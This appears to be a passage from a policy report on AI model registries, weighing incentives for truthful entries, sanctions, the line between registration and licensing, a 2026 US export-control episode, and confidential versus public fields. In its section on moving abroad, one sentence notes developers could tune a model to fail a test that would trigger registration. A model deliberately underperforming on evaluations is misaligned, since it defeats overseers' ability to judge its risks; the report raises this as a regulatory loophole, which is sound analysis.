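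Since 2024, the European Union has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and size to a European database. Operators can read the power figure from a meter, so it should be much more accurate than an estimate based on cooling fans. But operators do not have to provide an inventory of their AI chips, and the public can see only totals for each country and for the EU. If the EU published each site's name, address and power capacity, researchers could compare the entries with their own lists and report missing sites.

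## Benefits a model registry could attach to registration, and their costs

Chip records could help officials catch a false entry in a model registry, but they give a developer no reason to want its entry to be true. English landowners want accurate entries because they need the register to own, sell or borrow against a house. A government could try to give AI developers a similar reason by attaching a benefit to registration. The most plausible benefits are permission to deploy a model, access to chips or cloud services, eligibility for government contracts, a defence against lawsuits, insurance, and a single filing that several governments accept.

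### Nobody else claims the model

A land register settles which of several people has a right to a house. If one claimant owns it, the others don't, so each has a reason to register their own claim and challenge false ones. But hardly anyone disputes who owns an AI model. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and can sell access to them without proving ownership. Even if a thief copies the weights, the developer still has the original. A certificate of ownership would therefore be worth very little to the developer, and almost nobody would have a reason to contest it.

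There are some exceptions. If a model's weights are stolen, a registered hash could help the developer prove that it had that exact file on a certain date. If banks began to lend against model weights, a second lender would want to know about the first. Authors and publishers already dispute what went into some models, and they would have good reason to challenge a false entry about training data, because a developer that trained on their work without permission may owe them money.

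But governments mostly want to know about compute, dangerous abilities and security. A false answer about these puts the public at risk, and ordinary people have no way of knowing that it is false. Someone else has to challenge it, and the possible benefits differ mainly in who that would be:

| Benefit | Who would consult the register | Would a false entry lose the benefit? | Does it exist today? |
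|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to deploy | Regulators, business customers, app stores | Only if an official finds the error and is willing to stop sales | In China, and on paper in New York |
| Chips and cloud services | Chip sellers, cloud providers | Possibly, because they can compare the entry with their own records | Only as a proposal |
| Government contracts | Purchasing officials | Possibly, if an auditor or employee exposes it | For suppliers in general, but not for AI models |
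| Liability defence | Courts, injured people's lawyers | Probably, but only after some harm | Not in any AI register now in operation |
| Insurance | Insurers | Probably, when the developer makes a claim | Not in any AI register now in operation |
| One filing for several governments | Regulators elsewhere | Only if they share what they find | Within the European Union |

### Permission to deploy

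China's regulators can order an unregistered service offline. McKernon and colleagues would instead enforce registration through developers' customers. A business would have to verify that any qualifying model it used was registered, and would pay a fine if it didn't. For a large company, the fine could be a substantial percentage of turnover. They compare this duty to that of American pharmacists, who must verify that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription before dispensing a controlled drug. The rule could start 6 to 12 months after the registry opens, to give businesses time to learn about it. They expect it to work best between businesses, since prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste public money.

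The customer's check would take seconds and would show only that an entry exists. Buyers of land from foreign companies make a similar check, which has done little to expose missing or misleading information about the owners. But McKernon and colleagues also expect large customers to want a contractual guarantee that the model is properly registered. If the guarantee also covered the truth of the entry, a hospital that relied on a false statement about security could seek damages from the developer for breach of contract, which would give it a reason to look into the entry.

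### Chips and cloud services

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight of its frontier models. Countries without a certified system of oversight could not import the chips. This condition would be easier to enforce than most, because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the chip supply chain. By comparison, each product that the world's nuclear suppliers have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

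A cloud provider could check a registry entry for training compute against its own billing records, but it may not want to, because reporting a large customer could mean losing that customer. Google trains its own models on its own chips, so it would be both supplier and registrant. The law would have to make providers liable for ignoring obvious mismatches. A developer that already has its chips also has less to lose, at least until it needs newer ones.

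### Government contracts

Companies that want US federal contracts generally have to register in SAM.gov, a government database, and renew their registration every year. Agencies could similarly ask AI suppliers for an entry in the model registry, and yearly renewal would help keep it current.

Under the US False Claims Act, a private person who knows that a company has made a false claim for government money can sue on the government's behalf, and usually keeps 15% to 30% of any money recovered. If a government contract made payment depend on an accurate registry entry, an engineer who knew that the developer had understated its compute might receive $7.5 million to $15 million from a $50 million recovery. Few other arrangements would give employees such a strong incentive to expose a false entry. However, a developer with few government customers could do without the contracts.

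### Lawsuits and insurance

A legislature could give developers a partial defence in court if their entry was true and current when the harm occurred. This would come closest to the rivalry that keeps land records accurate, because an injured person's lawyer would want to prove the entry false. The lawyer could use the court's powers to demand internal records and question employees under oath, which is more scrutiny than most regulators would give a single entry.

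However, all this happens only after someone is harmed, and only if they can trace the harm to the model. A broad defence could also make people less safe, because a developer that truthfully registered weak security could avoid paying for the resulting harm and would have less reason to improve its security. A narrower rule would change only the burden of proof. Normally the injured person must show that the developer was careless, but a developer without a true entry would have to show that it was careful.

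An insurer would read the registry entry before selling a policy and again before paying a large claim. Insurance law commonly lets insurers cancel a policy if the customer obtained it by misstating an important fact, so a false entry could leave the developer without cover when it makes a claim. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers register their safety tests before running them, as is done with clinical trials, and include the data and measures they plan to use. Insurers would probably welcome this, because they could then see whether a developer had run ten tests and reported only the best three.

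Insurance can only partly discipline developers. Large developers can often cover their own losses. No insurer could pay for a true catastrophe, so premiums would not fully reflect that risk. Some insurers may also prefer to collect premiums for years and look for errors only when someone files a claim.

### One filing for several governments

Letting developers file once would lower C, the cost of filing, instead of raising B, the benefit. A developer that notifies the European Commission of a model does not have to notify each of the 27 member states. McKernon and colleagues would extend this through mutual recognition, in which one country accepts an entry made in another. According to Pillsbury (2026), a bipartisan US draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. That could also mean fewer filings for developers, but if Congress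 overrode a state register without creating a federal one, the information would be lost.

Avoiding separate filings would save a developer too little to change much by itself. If each filing cost $100,000, a developer that avoided four of them would save $400,000, about as much as New York's penalty for a year without a statement. Separate filings also let officials compare what a developer reports. If it gave Brussels and New York different compute figures, they could ask it to explain the difference.

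### Competitors

None of these benefits gives competitors a formal role, but they may know more about an entry than any official does. They hire each other's engineers, test each other's models and can estimate what a training run of a given size would achieve. They also lose out if a rival avoids the cost of safety duties by understating its compute.

Even so, a registry would be unwise to rely on competitors. A company that accuses a rival invites scrutiny of its own entry, so a small group of developers might prefer not to accuse each other. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which compulsory price disclosure weakened competition between petrol stations by making it easier for their operators to coordinate. Companies could also use complaints to delay a rival's product. A registry could accept evidence from competitors but would need its own staff to judge it.

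### A fine and a halt to sales

For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a year of New York's daily penalty comes to $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue. If the government stopped all its sales for 30 days instead, the developer would lose

$500 million × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $41 million

or 8% of its annual revenue. That is more than 110 times the penalty. (The loss of profit would be smaller if the developer saved on computing during the halt, and larger if customers left for good.)

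Neither sanction matters to a developer that doesn't expect anyone to discover its false entry. This table multiplies each by the chance that it follows from a false entry that stays on the register for a year:

| Chance of the sanction | Expected loss from the fine | Expected loss from the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | $3,650 | $411,000 |
| 5% | $18,250 | $2.05 million |
| 100% | $365,000 | $41.1 million |

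Suppose an honest entry would cost this developer $2 million more than a false one, perhaps because the true compute figure would bring expensive safety duties. The fine could not make honesty cheaper than lying, even if the government caught every false entry. The halt could, but only if the chance of it was about 5% or more. Officials could reach that level by auditing one entry in ten each year. If each audit had a 60% chance of exposing a false entry, the overall chance would be 6%.

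This assumes that officials who find a false entry will stop the developer's sales. They may hesitate, because a halt also hurts the hospitals, banks and software companies that use the model. The FDA has never imposed its fines for missing trial results, and those are a much smaller penalty than a halt in sales. A more believable threat might be to block the developer's next model until it corrects the entry for the current one. This would still cost the developer a good deal, but it wouldn't disrupt existing customers.

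Guha and colleagues mention some evidence that registration can itself improve honesty, as hedge funds misreported less after it became compulsory. They suggest that AI developers might similarly set up better internal procedures. But registration also brought hedge funds under closer supervision, so the effect might be weaker in a registry that only stores forms.

### When registration becomes a licence

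Guha and colleagues liken registration to ticking a box. It lets the government monitor an activity and respond when things go wrong, whereas licensing requires an agency to review an application and deliberate before it allows the activity. They add that the two often overlap. Pesticide "registration" in the United States, for example, involves weighing costs and benefits in detail before approval.

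Under registration, officials must accept any complete and truthful entry. If they can reject one because the model seems too dangerous, the developer needs a licence, whatever the law calls it. A ban on unregistered models does not have to become a licence, but it tempts officials to use it as one. Developers who can't sell anything until their entry is accepted will find it hard to resist delays, requests for more detail or informal suggestions.

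Guha and colleagues compare four ways to regulate AI and find serious difficulties with each:

| Approach | Difficulty of designing the rules | Difficulty of running the system |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to collect the information | Officials need the expertise to verify it |
| Registration | Size and compute may be poor guides to risk | Too many entries, evasion, overlapping agencies |
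| Licensing | A general-purpose model has no single use to test it for | Officials must approve, monitor and revoke licences |
| Auditing | Experts may not agree on what to measure | Auditors must stay independent, and their work is expensive |

A registry that attaches a strong benefit to registration can easily face several of these difficulties at once. It needs audits to ensure entries are true, and if officials can refuse entries, it also needs standards for doing so. McKernon and colleagues oppose combining a new registry with licensing because the tests that such standards would rely on are still immature.

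Review like the FDA's would also be too slow for a developer that updates its models every few weeks. The FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review a drug between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months to review a standard application in 2018. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA has begun to explore approving some later changes in advance, so that makers can update their products without a new application. Guha and colleagues point out that this may not suit general-purpose models, which change in less predictable ways.

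Some existing systems separate registration from licensing. American weapons makers must register with the State Department. Registration doesn't give them the right to export, but they generally need it before they can apply for an export licence. All medical device makers must register and list their products, but only the riskier devices need approval. An AI law could likewise accept every complete model entry automatically within a few days and leave any power to block a model to a separate law with its own standards and appeals.

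### America's voluntary framework

Events in the United States in 2026 show how a strong condition can work when the government doesn't publish its terms. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the order set up classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a period for government review before a model's release. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* noted that it was unclear what developers would get in return for early access, so B in the earlier model looked close to zero.

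That changed on June 12, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but the public lost access to both models. They returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner 2026). For the developer with $500 million in revenue, a complete 19-day halt in sales would cost about $26 million.

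On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners known to the government. The administration cleared a general release on July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the result a licensing system in practice.

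Two companies are too few to prove that the threat made OpenAI comply, since it might have agreed anyway to stay on good terms with the government. But OpenAI seems to have felt some pressure, because it said it did not believe that this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create a compulsory permit system without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block one. The Commerce Department instead used its existing export powers, which let it withdraw a model without a permit system. A law that carefully limits what a registry may do would not prevent this, because officials could still use a different law to punish a developer whose entry they disliked.

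In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it. According to Conner, outsiders still did not know in October which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The episode provides almost no evidence about data quality, because even if the government received excellent information, outsiders cannot compare it with other sources. A developer that has to satisfy secret standards may also care more about pleasing officials than about reporting accurately.

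### A weapon for the state

A government with power over model releases can use it to pressure companies for other purposes. The James Madison Institute warns that officials could start by asking for reasonable concessions and later use that power to restrict speech, as it says China has done. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly grants one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the other.

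Opinions differ on whether something like this has already happened. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was less worried about the model than keen to punish Anthropic after a long dispute over military uses. The Center for American Progress, although very critical of the administration, accepts that the controls may have been legitimate. The government could have made this easier to judge by publishing its reasons.

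The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure of any restriction on a model and to guarantee that developers can challenge it in court. A registry law could offer similar protections by listing the only grounds for rejecting or suspending an entry, such as a missing field or a proven falsehood, and requiring written reasons. It could also treat an entry as accepted if officials do not respond by a deadline. These rules would make the registry harder to abuse, but they would also give a dishonest developer more ways to delay a suspension. That risk seems acceptable, particularly if the registry isn't the government's only defence against a dangerous model.

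### Small developers, open models and moving abroad

Strict conditions may favour established companies. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion for bringing a new drug to market, and a study finding that makers of new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from companies already in the market. Professional licensing carries a similar risk, since lobbying by doctors makes a state more likely to license health care occupations. A model registry would cost far less than a drug approval, but its requirements could grow, and the largest developers would have the most influence over any additions.

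Exempting small companies from registration spares them the burden but may leave out important ones. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a rule covering only companies with many users would have missed it. A compute threshold would miss fewer companies of this kind, and any company that can pay for 10^26 FLOP of training can probably afford to register.

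A registry has less leverage over open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models. A developer can't take back copies that people already have, so the threat to halt deployment works only before release. A volunteer group may also have no revenue to fine. Guha and colleagues worry that heavy duties would discourage the open research that produces much of what governments know about these models. They counted more than 120,000 models on Hugging Face. If 1% had to register, the office would receive more than 1,200 entries, many of them from people without lawyers. A high threshold would exclude nearly all of these, and the few developers still covered could file a short form that links to documents they have already published.

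Open weights also raise a constitutional question in the United States, where courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should have free speech protections even if they do not. Requiring developers to file when they publish weights would probably be easier to defend than requiring them to get permission first.

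Developers could respond to a strict registry by working elsewhere or by changing their products. After the United States restricted exports of its fastest chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the threshold. AI developers could similarly train a model just below the compute limit, or tune it to fail a test if passing would trigger registration. RANE warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

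A government can reduce developers' incentive to leave by applying the rule to models sold in its territory, as New York does, instead of models trained there. This works for large markets, but developers might stop offering their models in a small country. A rule about sales also doesn't cover a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally.

### Public or secret entries

McKernon and colleagues would keep almost everything in the registry confidential at first. The locations of data centres and the names of people with access to the weights could help criminals. Details of algorithms and training data could help competitors or encourage a race between developers. A confidential registry would also be quicker to set up and would face less resistance from the industry. The concern about competitors has some support from Guha and colleagues, who say companies have turned the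 American freedom of information law largely into a tool for legal corporate espionage.

But secrecy would remove one of the easiest ways to check entries. Campaigners found thousands of suspicious entries in the British ownership register because they could download it, and researchers can list overdue trial results because the trial registry is public. If only officials could read the entries, the registry's accuracy would depend on how many experts they employed. Several of the benefits above would also stop working, because an insurer, for example, couldn't challenge a compute figure it wasn't allowed to see.

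A registry could show different fields to different readers. The public could see the developer, the model's name and version, the release date, the hash of any published weights and the date when the developer last confirmed the entry. Compute could appear as a broad range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, which would let outsiders spot a gross error without revealing the exact figure. Insurers, large customers and approved auditors could see more under a duty of confidentiality, and only the government would see the most sensitive security details. The registry could also delay publishing a secret until it has lost most of its commercial value, as British law now allows for some clinical trials.

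A published hash could reveal later tampering with even the confidential fields. When a developer files its entry, the registry would combine the confidential text with a long random number and publish the hash of the result. Outsiders could not work out the text from the hash, and the random number would stop them from checking guesses against it. If the entry later became evidence in a lawsuit, the court could recompute the hash and see whether anyone had changed the text since it was filed.
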